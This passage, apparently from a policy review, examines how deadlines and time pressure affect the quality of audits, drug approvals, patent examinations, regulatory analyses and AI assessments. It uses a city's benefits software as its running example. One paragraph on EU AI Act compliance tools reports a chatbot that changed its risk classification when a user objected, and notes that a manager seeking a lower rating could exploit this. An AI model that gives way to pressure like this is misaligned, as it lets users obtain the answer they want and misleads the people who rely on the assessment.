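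Low and Tan found that auditors who knew about a tight time limit while they were still planning did better than those who learned of it later, and improved further when researchers told them to look for more efficient methods. They gained by spending their time on the most useful tests rather than by working faster. Compliance dates usually come with months of notice, so experiments that impose a time limit without warning may overstate how much short deadlines harm assessment quality in organisations that use that notice to plan.

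### Students with official AI forms

Johnson and Heidari studied people filling in AI assessment forms, but didn't vary the time allowed. In March 2023, 38 students from a course on AI and society worked in teams of three or four during one 80-minute online class. Each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. Each team assessed one of two invented products, using a form from the US Chief Information Officers Council, the Treasury Board of Canada or Microsoft. Both products used a lifelike video chatbot, one for general use and the other for first interviews with job applicants.

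The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise. Half of them changed their minds about which of seven values, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Their average concern about this type of AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Afterwards they mentioned harms that nobody had listed before, such as job losses among people who never use the product, and more of them suggested ways to reduce the harms. The researchers ran no significance tests. Every team had a form, so some of the change could have come from an hour's discussion with classmates rather than from the form.

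The forms steered what students worried about. Five who used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping as a top concern afterwards, and nobody with the other forms did. Several who used the American form brought up children, and it was the only one of the three with a question about effects on under-18s. So a form can find hazards, which the calculation in the previous section ignored when it treated the 12 hours of form-filling as pure cost. It seems to find mainly the hazards that its designers had thought of. One student complained that the Canadian form never made them consider which groups the system might harm most. For the benefits software, that is the question that would bring up families with irregular wages. (The Canadian form has since gained questions about accessibility.)

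Many of the complaints were about whether anyone could complete the forms properly. The students had one paragraph about their product, roughly what a team would know at the ideas stage, and several said it wasn't enough. One team "made a lot of assumptions" about how people would use the system. Technical students didn't understand the legal questions, and some students didn't know who would review their answers or how. Another student noticed that the Canadian form gave credit for having a procedure without specifying what it should contain.

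These obstacles suggest that an extra hour with the form would not have helped the students much, because they needed facts about the product and someone who knew the law. In the city, more time would help if the manager used it to get test results from the vendor, and much less if they spent it rewording answers.

### Automated compliance checkers

A manager without time or a lawyer may use an online tool. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 free tools that help people work out their duties under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. One had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Most tools use fixed rules, and only two are AI chatbots.

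Eight of the tools ask questions and then produce a report. The researchers ran six fictional systems through each tool, which gave them 48 reports. The systems included software that reads employees' emotions at work, which the act prohibits; a program that screens job applications, which the act treats as high-risk; and a spam filter, which the act hardly regulates.

Tao and colleagues don't give an overall rate of agreement between the tools, but they found cases where differences in wording would lead to different answers. One tool treated all real-time biometric identification, such as recognising faces on live video, as prohibited. Another asked whether the system was for law enforcement in public places, which is closer to what the act bans. None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. The researchers answered the questions from prepared fact sheets,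 so a hurried manager who misread a term would probably get worse results.

All eight questionnaires gave a risk level and listed legal duties, but only four classified the user as the system's provider or as an organisation using it, though the two have different duties. Average report length ranged from 46 to 1,023 words, but the tools with the shortest and longest reports covered the same number of the eight topics the researchers looked for. Only three of all 12 tools covered the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which the act requires of certain organisations that use high-risk AI. A user could therefore learn that a system was high-risk but not that they might have to assess its effects on people's rights.

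The reports also tended to be general. About 65% of sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13% to 23% in collections of text that linguists use to study hedging. Some of this hedging is justified, because the law depends on facts that a questionnaire doesn't ask about, but the reports often failed to say which fact would settle the matter. Of 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 gave no practical instruction. Most of those restated a legal duty, which may be all that a tool for classifying systems is meant to do. The researchers didn't measure how much text the reports on different systems shared.

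When asked the same question, one of the chatbots wrongly called a system prohibited when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but correctly called it high-risk when it ran on the newer GPT-5. In another conversation, it changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk when the user objected. This corrected an error, but a manager who wanted a lower rating could object in the same way. Both models are now out of date, and newer ones may well make fewer classification errors, but better legal knowledge wouldn't necessarily stop a chatbot from giving way to a user who wants a particular answer.

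These examples concern classification, which is a small part of an assessment. Language models can also draft the whole document, and some US agencies have begun using them this way for environmental reviews. To test this fairly, researchers would have to count the hours staff spend checking the draft as well as the hours they save on writing it, and check each factual claim against the records. They could also give the model two versions of the benefits software that differ in one important fact, such as whether the vendor tested it on pensioners or on working families. If both drafts raised the same hazards, the model would be producing boilerplate.

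### From the laboratory to the office

Because researchers assign time limits at random, experiments can show that a shorter limit causes worse work, which is very hard to establish from office records. Researchers can also plant errors in the material and count how many participants find. But the limits in these experiments last minutes, and a 15-minute limit may not have the same effect as a six-week one. Over six weeks, people can look things up, ask a colleague, work late or request an extension, but they can also forget about the job for a month. Arnold and colleagues note that auditors often work unrecorded hours to finish what doesn't fit the time budget, which would make real time limits less harmful than experimental ones.

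Other evidence suggests that laboratory experiments understate the harm from time pressure. In a 1978 survey that Arnold and colleagues cite, 60% of respondents admitted to signing off audit work early because of time pressure, which people are less likely to do when a researcher is watching. Pietsch and Messier also report a study in which audit supervisors were less likely to report a false sign-off by a junior colleague who had been under heavy time pressure, so a tight limit may weaken the checks on the work as well as the work itself.

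In an experiment, the researcher also sets the time limit and supplies all the documents. In interviews that Pietsch and Messier cite, staff at audited companies said they could put auditors under time pressure by setting early deadlines and holding back evidence, and that this gave them some influence over how thoroughly the auditors worked. The vendor of the city's software could do the same by sending its test results in the last week of March.

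## When reviewers get less time: medicines, patents and company accounts

Laws and staffing rules sometimes change how much time professional reviewers get, and researchers can use these changes to test the effect of review time. Suppose the city cut the privacy officer's time from 30 days to 15 for every assessment that arrives after 1 January. The files would be much the same in December and January, so a jump in approvals of harmful systems would probably come from the shorter limit. Comparing the city with a neighbour that kept its 30 days would make the test stronger, because if the real cause were a vendor that started selling bad software across the state in January, approvals of harmful systems would rise there too.

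The method works only if the rule changes reviewers' time and little else, and if good decisions can be told from bad ones without asking the reviewer. The studies of medicines, patents and company accounts meet these conditions to different degrees. The people in them were doing their normal jobs, unlike the auditors with 15-minute tasks.

### The clock at the drug regulator

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, drug companies would pay fees that the agency could spend on staff, and in return the agency would finish nine out of ten reviews on time. The deadline for standard drugs was 12 months, which Congress cut to ten in 1997.

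Carpenter and colleagues used data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to study how deadlines affected the timing of approvals. Among priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in month six, when the deadline fell, as in month four. It then fell nearly twelvefold by month eight. Before 1992, approval was less likely in month six than in month four or month eight. For standard drugs, the chance of approval peaked in month 12 under the first deadline and in month ten under the second. This shift is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

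The effect of deadlines on drug safety is harder to study than their effect on approval timing. Carpenter and two co-authors published the first result on safety in March 2008, and KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* summarises it. Of 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 were approved in the two months before their deadline. Of those 97, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or had to carry a new "black box" warning, compared with 3% of the other 216. A black box warning is the most prominent kind on a US drug label.

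This result comes from comparing drugs approved near the deadline with drugs approved at other times, mostly under the same law, and approval dates aren't random. Harder cases may finish later, as in the study of patent filings, and a doubtful drug might do more harm whether or not reviewers hurried. Carpenter said at the time that nobody could point to a single drug and claim that two more months would have made the difference. The FDA's list of withdrawn drugs includes Vioxx, a painkiller approved after 5.9 months on a six-month clock, which left the market in 2004. It also includes Posicor, a blood pressure drug that took 15.3 months and two rounds of review and stayed on the market for less than a year.

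### The argument over the figures

The FDA objected at once. Its records of approval times differed from Carpenter's, and its head of drug evaluation, Janet Woodcock, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready. Another official said he had authorised managers to miss a deadline if they needed to. These accounts may be true of individual drugs, but the pile-up of approvals shows that the deadlines affected a great many decisions.

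In July 2008 Carpenter published a correction. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*, he admitted leaving out "four or five" black box warnings but said the FDA had also missed many. His new figures were 15% for 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for 226 others. The FDA published its own data, also on 88 and 226 drugs, and tested withdrawals and warnings separately. Of the drugs approved near the deadline, 5.7% were withdrawn and 11.4% received new warnings, compared with 2.7% and 8.4% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

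Some drugs had both a warning and a withdrawal. Counting each drug on the FDA's lists once makes its figures comparable with Carpenter's:

| Source of the count | Severe problems, approved near the deadline | Severe problems, approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| First study, March 2008 | 14 of 97 (14%) | 7 of 216 (3%) |
| Carpenter's correction, July 2008 | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 |
| FDA's lists | 13 of 88 (15%) | 23 of 226 (10%) |

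The two sides therefore agree closely on the drugs approved near the deadline. They disagree about the others, where Carpenter's 5% implies about 11 problem drugs and the FDA lists 23. With 11, the gap between the groups is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with 23 it easily could be. Eight of the FDA's 23 were psychiatric drugs. Two pairs of these received their warnings on the same day, and three of those four drugs received them years after approval. Without the eight, the FDA's rate for the comparison group would be about 7%. So the result depends heavily on which late warnings are counted as problems a reviewer should have caught.

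Carpenter and colleagues (2012) studied 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the year, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The second figure is very imprecise because so few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons, and its standard error is compatible with anything from about 1.5 to about 32 times. The main finding was supported by a further comparison with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the deadline existed, which is closer to a before-and-after test.

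Carpenter and colleagues suspect that rushing causes harm at the end of a review, when the FDA settles the label and may consult outside advisers. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about the rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed with a deadline were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed without one, and there was weaker evidence that drugs approved just before the deadline were the least likely. The label tells doctors who should not take the drug and what dose is safe. The city's equivalent would be the conditions attached to the software, such as continuing to pay families until an investigator finds evidence of fraud. A manager would probably write those conditions last, and the auditors in Mocadlo's experiment did worst on the work they left until last.

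FDA staff have continued to dispute the link. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment on the 2012 paper, argue that it omits obvious confounding variables and contains clear data errors. After correcting the data and adding variables, they found that the relationship was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Schick, Miller, Lanthier and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, examined 219 drugs and found that review timing didn't predict boxed warnings or safety withdrawals. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, explains that they measured timing by how close to its goal date a drug was approved. Schick and colleagues conclude that reviewers may be unable to foresee these problems from the data they have, in which case more time wouldn't help.

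That would be a serious objection, but the test was fairly weak. The sample starts with drugs submitted in late November 1997, so it leaves out nearly five years in which the deadlines applied and six of the 11 withdrawn drugs on the FDA's 2008 list. With only 11 withdrawals and 30 new warnings in the sample, the researchers could also have missed a moderate effect.

Downing and colleagues, who were on neither side of the debate, provide some of the best evidence. According to Healio's *Almost one-third of FDA-approved therapeutics had postmarket safety events* (2017), they followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of nearly 12 years. Drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events as others (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). These events included FDA safety communications, which are less drastic than black box warnings.

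Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as others (0.46 times). This suggests that speed alone isn't dangerous, though quick reviews may simply be the easy ones. A priority drug approved in the last days of its six-month clock was both reviewed quickly and approved near a deadline, and the two effects would roughly cancel out (1.9 × 0.46 ≈ 0.9). The added risk near a deadline is therefore relative to drugs whose reviews took about as long but didn't finish against a deadline.

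Drugs approved just before the deadline probably have more safety problems, though the size of the difference is uncertain and part of it may come from harder cases. The FDA's deadline is most like the privacy officer's 30 days. It is less like the city's compliance date or launch date, which limit the person who has to collect the evidence.

The city has two disadvantages that the FDA did not have. The FDA's reviewers start with an application that can run to 100,000 pages, based on trials that took years. In the city, nobody may have looked for hazards before the manager starts the assessment, so a short deadline would leave less time for research as well as checking. The FDA also received money along with its deadlines. Its drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, while the city has two people who know how to do the work. If time pressure harmed decisions at the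 FDA, it would probably harm them more in the city, although the odds ratios for drugs can't be used to estimate how much more.

### The December surge

Regulators also hurry when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines drug approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. December accounted for 18.64% of them, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. In the United States, they rose in the week before Thanksgiving but not before Lunar New Year, while the reverse was true in the Asian countries.

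Cohen and colleagues think this pattern arises because regulators want to finish pending work before a natural break. No formal target explains it, because the official time limits run from the day each application arrives and differ between countries, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs approved that year for the same disease. The estimate was statistically strong for Europe but weaker for the United States, where it was significant only at the 10% level in the stricter comparison. The harm also seemed to grow with the size of the backlog. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reported adverse effects in the United States, and the figure for Europe was similar.

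Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations. To check whether regulators save their hardest cases for the end of the year, they looked at novelty, disease and priority status. December drugs were no more novel than others, and the effect remained after adjusting for the other two. It also remained after they adjusted for American sales and use, since drugs taken by more people collect more reports. To check whether companies time risky applications to land in a busy month, they took the American drugs with known application dates and worked out when each would have been approved if its review had run exactly to schedule. Drugs due in December had no more adverse effects than others, which suggests that the problem lies in when regulators actually decided.

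This is a better test than comparing drugs by approval date alone, because an application's deadline depends on when it arrived. But like the work of Carpenter and colleagues, the study can't show whether hurried regulators also turned down good drugs, because it has no dates for rejections.

The estimate of deaths rests on several assumptions. About 77 drugs win approval in the United States and the European Union each December, and a typical drug approved in another month has about 1,200 reports of adverse effects. An extra 20% for each of the 77 drugs comes to roughly 18,500 more reports. About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives 1,400 deaths a year, and other plausible assumptions raise the total to as many as 9,000. The range is a rough indication of scale, because the reports cover suspected harms that may be unconfirmed, and doctors don't report every case.

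Cohen and colleagues also say the overall effect on welfare is unclear. If regulators are normally too cautious, laxer reviews in December could bring them closer to the right standard, and the data don't include the patients whom the extra drugs helped. Even then, they argue, it would make little sense to relax the standard only at the end of the year. They suggest, among other things, re-examining December approvals in January.

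The study implies that the city would still rush some assessments without a legal deadline. If the manager wanted to finish four assessments before the summer holiday, they might get less care than they would in October. A compliance date of 30 June would add to the workload before the holiday. City officials probably want to clear pending work much as drug regulators do, so the study's findings on this behaviour should apply to the city better than its figures for harm do.

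### Patent examiners after a promotion

Patents offer a much larger test, and in some ways a cleaner one. The US Patent Office is supposed to grant patents only for inventions that are new and not obvious, so an examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, for anything that would rule out a patent. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) reports that examiners spend an average of only 19 hours on an application, including reading it, searching, and arguing with the applicant's lawyer.

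The Patent Office expects senior examiners to work faster, so each promotion cuts the time allowed per application by 10% to 15%. For an application about artificial intelligence, examiners at the lowest grade in the study's comparison get 45.1 hours, and those at the highest get 23.4. For compound tools, a simpler field, the time falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

Frakes and Wasserman used 1.4 million patent applications decided between 2002 and 2012 to follow individual examiners through promotions, which cut the time they had for each application. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within each technical field, so promoted examiners don't receive systematically worse inventions. Examiners with less time searched less and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which are among the slowest to write because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. Cutting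 the time roughly in half raised the share of applications granted by 9 to 19 percentage points. The extra patents also looked weaker, since owners were less likely to renew them and later patents were less likely to cite them.

The main rival explanation is seniority. Experienced examiners might grant more patents because they know the field, or because nobody checks their work. Frakes and Wasserman separated the effects of experience and promotion by comparing examiners' years of experience with their promotion dates, which don't coincide exactly. In one version of the analysis, examiners granted fewer patents as they gained experience, but more at each promotion. Supervision loosens at the top grades, but the lower promotions cut the time allowed for each application without changing supervision. Frakes and Wasserman also assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.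 If examiners were too strict before promotion, some of the extra grants would be improvements.

Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, compared American decisions on drug patents with decisions on the same inventions at the European Patent Office, which many specialists regard as more rigorous. They separated patents on a drug's active ingredient from "secondary" patents on features such as the dose or the way a patient takes it. After an examiner was promoted, the share of secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about ten percentage points. There was no such effect for active ingredients. Deciding whether a new dose was obvious takes more searching and judgement than looking up a chemical structure.

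The effect was stronger when American examiners couldn't have seen the European office's search results, which suggests that another reviewer's work can make up for some lost time. In the city, a rushed assessment would suffer less if the manager could read a good assessment of the same software from elsewhere, provided that the claimants were similar.

Frakes and Wasserman also studied a change in examiners' time that didn't involve promotion. In February 2010 the Patent Office gave all examiners two more hours for each application. The quality of secondary patents rose afterwards, judged by European decisions and by how often patents ended up in court. Most drug examiners had been getting 18 to 25 hours, so the improvement after such a small increase suggests that the earlier limit was tight enough to affect quality.

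Some legal scholars think it is cheaper to let the courts deal with the few patents that matter enough to be challenged than to give examiners more time. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman estimated the effect of giving examiners 50% more time for one year's reviews of secondary drug patents. The savings on later lawsuits alone would exceed the cost of the extra hours. Cheaper generic drugs would also reach the market sooner, by a total of 16.9 years across all the drugs affected. The gain to patients from existing drugs would far exceed the cost, but weaker patent protection could discourage companies from developing new drugs. Frakes and Wasserman say the value of the extra time depends on how large the loss from this would be.

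The patent studies are the most relevant to the city's privacy officer, especially if unfinished reviews count as approvals. The Patent Office presumes that an application is valid when it arrives, and an examiner who can't state a reason for rejection has to grant the patent. A failed search therefore leads to approval, just as an unfinished review by the officer would if approval were the default.

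These results apply less well to the manager, who wants the software, whereas an examiner gains little from granting a particular patent. Less time could therefore harm an assessment more than a patent review, or not at all if the director has already decided. A company can also hire lawyers to challenge a bad patent, which is harder for a family that has just lost its housing benefit.

### Company accounts on a shorter timetable

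Of the three cases, annual reports are the most like work done to a compliance deadline, because the company prepares the document itself and an outside auditor checks it before the legal filing date. US public companies used to have 90 days after the end of their financial year to file. In 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, decided to cut the limit to 75 days for companies with at least $75 million of shares in public hands. The change applied to financial years ending from mid-December 2003. Three years later the limit fell to 60 days for companies above $700 million, while the smallest companies still had 90 days.

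Companies just above $75 million lost 15 days and similar ones just below lost none, which makes them natural to compare. Lambert, Jones, Brazel and Showalter used these changes in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality* (2017) and found that companies' earnings figures became less reliable when the rule forced auditors to finish sooner. The effect was greater among the smaller companies it covered. Researchers usually infer reliability from how far reported profits depend on accounting estimates instead of cash received, which is a much less direct sign of trouble than a drug leaving the market.

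The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 complicates the comparison. It required auditors to examine the internal controls of many of the same companies, starting with financial years that ended from November 2004. Auditors of companies above the $75 million line therefore had more work soon after they lost the 15 days. The added work could explain part of any drop in quality, although an organisation with a new AI rule will often face both more work and less time.

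The size of the organisation probably matters for AI assessments too. Large companies have finance departments that can close the books early. Many were already filing before the old deadline, so a shorter one would have changed little for them. A small company may depend on a handful of people who are also running the business in January. A state government with an AI office could probably cope with losing 15 days more easily than the city, which has two people for nine systems.

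Companies also had advantages that the city lacks. They knew about the change more than a year ahead, and they prepare the same kind of report every year, so they could adjust their routines once and reuse them. The city's manager would be doing a first assessment of software that ranks benefit claims. The second or third assessment should go faster, so a time limit that was too short for the first might be long enough for later ones.

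## Comparing large sets of official documents

The studies of drugs, patents and company accounts judge reviewers by what happened after their decisions. Researchers can also judge the written assessments, by scoring them against a list of questions or using software to look for copied text. These methods can cover more documents than an experiment could, but they make it harder to tell why an assessment is poor.

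### A 60-point score for official analyses

A US agency that plans a rule with a large economic effect, usually $100 million a year or more, has to write a regulatory impact analysis, which a White House office reviews. Much like the city's assessment of its benefits software, the analysis describes the problem, compares solutions and estimates the good and harm each would do.

In 2009 the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, began scoring these analyses from 0 to 5 on each of 12 questions, for a maximum of 60 points. *Does OIRA Review Improve the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis?* (McLaughlin and Ellig, 2011) lists the questions in three equal groups. The openness questions ask whether a lay reader could find and follow the analysis and check its data. The analysis questions ask how well the agency showed that the problem was real, what the rule would achieve,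 what the alternatives were, and what each would cost. The last group asks whether the agency used the analysis in its decision and planned to check the results later.

Scores are typically low; the 45 major rules that agencies proposed in 2008 averaged 27 points. Like the completeness scores that environmental researchers use, these scores measure only procedural quality, because the scorers didn't check whether an agency's predictions came true.

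### Health and security rules written in a hurry

The eight hurried health insurance rules of 2010 scored much lower. Conover and Ellig report that the best of them scored 25, compared with 43 for the best rule of 2008 and 48 for the best of 2009. Comparing best scores favours the larger groups, since the highest of 45 scores will usually exceed the highest of eight, but 25 is also below the average for 2008.

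The agencies did not estimate the dollar value of the benefits of any of the eight rules. For the rule on appeals against insurers' decisions, the agencies considered no alternatives, though Conover and Ellig think they must have known of at least three. For a subsidy to keep early retirees insured, the agencies overlooked employers who would have kept paying without it, and so overstated how many people it would help. The city's assessment would make the same mistake if it counted every fraud the new software caught as a gain, including those that investigators were already catching.

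Conover and Ellig (2012) report in *Rushed Regulation Reform* that the health rules scored best on openness, where points are easiest to earn, and got fewer than half of the points for analysis. The scorers found almost no evidence that the agencies had used the analyses to make decisions.

The Department of Homeland Security, set up after the attacks of September 2001, had produced similar work under President Bush. Between 2003 and 2007 it issued seven major rules without first publishing a proposal, and Congress had told it to issue five of them as soon as practicable. The six that regulated people's conduct earned only a quarter of the points for analysis. Rules the department issued through the normal procedure in those years scored considerably higher, so its inexperience can't fully explain the low scores.

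The White House office also reviewed these rules quickly, spending an average of five days on each health rule and 22 on each homeland security rule, compared with 27 days for major proposed rules in 2009 and 56 in 2008. The homeland security rules were in review more than four times as long as the health rules but scored about as badly, which suggests that most of the problems arose before the review began. Review time is a rough measure, though. McLaughlin and Ellig point out that a rule can sit untouched for a month, and that the office often commented on drafts before the official review started.

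### Rules issued without prior comment

Both groups consisted of interim final rules, which take effect without a published proposal. Gersen and O'Connell studied federal rules from April 1983 to October 2003 and found that a legal deadline made agencies 50% more likely to issue a rule this way. According to McLaughlin and Ellig, the same study found that significant rules with deadlines had fewer public comment periods.

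An agency can still ask for comments on an interim final rule after it takes effect and then change the rule, but according to Conover and Ellig this happens less often than under the normal procedure. By then the agency has committed itself, and the people it regulates have begun to comply. If the city invited comments on its benefits software in May, a month after the launch, the tenants' group could still write in about seasonal workers, but some of those workers would already have missed their rent.

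Congress may set deadlines mostly for rules that are already urgent, so these figures don't prove that the deadlines caused the agencies to skip the comments. For the health rules, however, the agencies gave the legal deadlines as their reason.

### Haste or politics?

The rushed rules were also the policies their presidents cared about most. *Presidential priorities, congressional control, and the quality of regulatory analysis* (Ellig and Conover, 2014) compares 13 interim final rules with 111 ordinary proposed rules to separate the effects of haste and presidential priority. The interim final rules averaged 5.6 out of 20 points for analysis, and the proposed rules averaged 8.9. Ellig and Conover conclude that the low quality came from presidential priority and very tight deadlines together, and that neither was enough alone.

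In *Appendices to Presidential priorities, congressional control, and the quality of regulatory analysis*, Ellig and Conover looked separately at 82 rules that regulate conduct, adjusting for the agency, the subject, the president and how much choice Congress had left to the agency. Interim final rules still scored significantly lower. Once the models accounted for interim final status, a legal deadline made no significant difference.

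That result has two weaknesses. All 13 interim final rules concerned health reform or homeland security, so the data include no rushed interim final rule that wasn't a presidential priority. And if a deadline causes an agency to skip the proposal stage, adjusting for the skipped stage hides part of the deadline's effect. The combination of a deadline, a skipped proposal stage and presidential priority is associated with poor analysis, but the study can't separate the effects of the three.

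The 2008 rules illustrate how easily a comparison of this kind can mislead. McLaughlin and Ellig found that rules with a deadline in law averaged 22.1 points and those without averaged 29.2. Most of the rules with deadlines, however, were "transfer" rules, which set how the government spends or collects money, such as the fees it pays doctors. Agencies analyse transfer rules poorly whether or not they are in a hurry. Splitting McLaughlin and Ellig's scores by type reverses the result:

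| Type of rule proposed in 2008 | Average score with a deadline in law | Average score without one |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer rules | 17.9 (9 rules) | 15.8 (6 rules) |
| Rules that regulate conduct | 34.7 (3 rules) | 32.2 (27 rules) |
| All rules | 22.1 (12 rules) | 29.2 (33 rules) |

Within each type, the rules with deadlines scored slightly higher. There are far too few rules to show that deadlines help, but the comparison removes the evidence that deadlines in general did harm that year. The best analysis of 2008, on fuel economy standards for cars, had a deadline set by law, and the second best, on lead in the air, had one set by a court. A loose deadline needn't harm an analysis, but the health rules had only months.

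The scorers could also have been biased. The Mercatus Center is sceptical of much regulation, and Ellig (2016), in *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, explains that the center's scholars have filed comments on individual rules since 1997, including many during the scoring project. The scorers almost certainly knew which rule they were reading. A general dislike of regulation would lower every score without changing the gaps between groups much, but a particular dislike of the health law would widen them. The low scores for a Republican president's security rules make simple partisanship less likely. Having supporters of the health law score the same analyses would be a stronger check.

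There is fairly good evidence that these hurried rules had thin analysis, but only weak evidence that the deadline caused it. For AI assessments, a short deadline and leaders' earlier promises to use a system may matter more together than separately. An organisation told to assess its systems within months will often have leaders who have already promised to use them, as the city's director has.

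### The last months of a presidency

A departing president faces a deadline unrelated to any particular rule, because a successor may drop whatever the agencies haven't finished by inauguration day. In May 2008 the Bush White House tried to prevent a last-minute rush by telling agencies to propose by 1 June any rule they wanted to complete.

Some rules missed that date but still became final between the election and the inauguration. McLaughlin and Ellig found six of these that regulated conduct. The six rules averaged 26.2 points, compared with 34 for the other 24 rules of that type. Their White House reviews were no shorter than usual, so the lower scores probably came from the agencies' own work.

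Ellig, McLaughlin and Morrall (2013), in *Continuity, change, and priorities*, extended the comparison to rules proposed in 2009 and 2010. As they explain in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating at Midnight*, end-of-term rules as a whole scored only slightly lower than others, and the gap wasn't statistically significant, but it was for rules proposed after 1 June. This is what one would expect if haste lowered the scores, because those rules had the least time between proposal and completion.

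The late rules may have scored lower for other reasons, such as weaker staff or more contentious rules at the agencies that missed the June date. In Ellig and Conover's later models, which adjusted for more differences between rules, the late rules no longer scored significantly lower. Rules that missed the date and were left for the Obama administration to finish also scored lower on use of analysis. Ellig and colleagues suggest that outgoing officials may have seen less need to justify a decision that someone else would make.

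### How software finds copied text

Scoring takes a trained reader for every document, but software can search thousands of documents for reused text. A method called local alignment does this better than comparing lists of words. It looks for the best-matching stretches of two texts, keeping the words in order and allowing for small differences, as Linder, Desmarais and colleagues explain in *Text as Policy* (2018), which applied the method to about 500,000 bills from US state legislatures.

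The researcher first decides how many points to give for a matching word and how many to take away for a mismatch or a gap, where one text has an extra word. The free program *align_local* normally gives two points for a match and takes away one for a mismatch or a gap. Suppose two cities' assessments contain these made-up sentences:

- "The software ranks claims from 40,000 households by likelihood of fraud."
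- "Our new software ranks benefit claims from 9,000 households each month."

The best alignment starts at "software", because the words before it don't match and would only cost points.

| First city | Second city | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| software | software | +2 | 2 |
| ranks | ranks | +2 | 4 |
| (gap) | benefit | −1 | 3 |
| claims | claims | +2 | 5 |
| from | from | +2 | 7 |
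| 40,000 | 9,000 | −1 | 6 |
| households | households | +2 | 8 |
| by | each | −1 | 7 |

The total peaks at 8 on the word "households", so the program reports the stretch from "software" to "households" with a score of 8. To find it, the program fills in a grid with a row for each word of one text and a column for each word of the other. Each cell holds the best score of any alignment that ends at that pair of words, or zero if that score would be negative. Resetting to zero lets a new match begin anywhere, so the program can find one copied paragraph in two long documents that are otherwise unrelated.

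Word order matters too. "The city pays the vendor" and "the vendor pays the city" contain the same words, so a method that only counts words would treat them as identical. Local alignment gives them a score of 5, compared with 10 for two identical five-word sentences.

### A thousand environmental statements

Ulibarri and colleagues used local alignment on 1,015 environmental impact statements that 22 US agencies published from 2013 to 2020. Their data record, *Plain-text conversions of U.S. Final Environmental Impact Statements from 2013-2020* (2021), describes how they chose the documents. They downloaded final statements from the Environmental Protection Agency's online collection and kept those from agencies with at least five. They left out statements that one agency had adopted from another, and kept only one when two agencies had filed nearly identical documents for the same project,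 because this shared work would have looked like heavy copying.

They then estimated how reuse varied with the agency, the authors, the type and location of the project, and whether a consulting firm was used. Because most reuse had a practical reason or came from shared authors or consultants, they concluded that agencies mostly weren't treating the documents as a formality.

This is the best available evidence against treating reused text as a sign of empty compliance. If agencies were filling pages only to satisfy the law, the same passages would probably appear in statements about quite different projects by different people. Reuse is harder to interpret when statements share a consultant. A firm that has studied ten wind farms may reuse a passage because it learned what matters or because pasting is easy, and the software would find the same match either way.

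Full statements are also among the more careful environmental reviews, and the agencies expect opponents to read them. This study doesn't cover the far more common short assessments, which are closer in length to what the city's manager would write and could contain more thoughtless copying.

### Landslide warnings for gas pipelines

Reused text can be accurate and still leave readers poorly informed. *Recycled text and risk communication in natural gas pipeline environmental impact assessments* (Hileman, Angst and colleagues, 2021) compared the text on landslides in the assessments of 46 very large US gas pipelines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses interstate pipelines, approved all 46 between 1997 and 2019. Half of the pipelines crossed no ground at high risk of landslides, while the Mountain Valley Pipeline in Virginia and West Virginia crossed about 225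 miles of it.

The researchers gave each pair of pipelines a text similarity score from 0 to 1, based on words that were common in the two pipelines' assessments but rare in the others. They also scored how similar the two pipelines' landslide risks were, and subtracted this from the text score. A result near 1 would mean almost the same words about very different risks. No pair scored above 0.7, and only 13 of the 946 pairs scored between 0.41 and 0.7. Assessments of riskier pipelines also tended to have more sentences about landslides, so the writers were adjusting the text to the risk to some extent.

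But some of the matches are troubling. The assessments of the Constitution Pipeline, which was to cross no high-risk ground, and the Mountain Valley Pipeline use nearly the same words to say that "several locations were identified" as susceptible, and then give the miles in each state. The figures and risk ratings differ, so neither passage contains a copying error. However, a resident reading only the Mountain Valley assessment could not tell that it describes more high-risk ground than any of the other 45. Landslides hit that route repeatedly during construction, and in 2019 the company reported that one had made a house downhill unsafe to live in.

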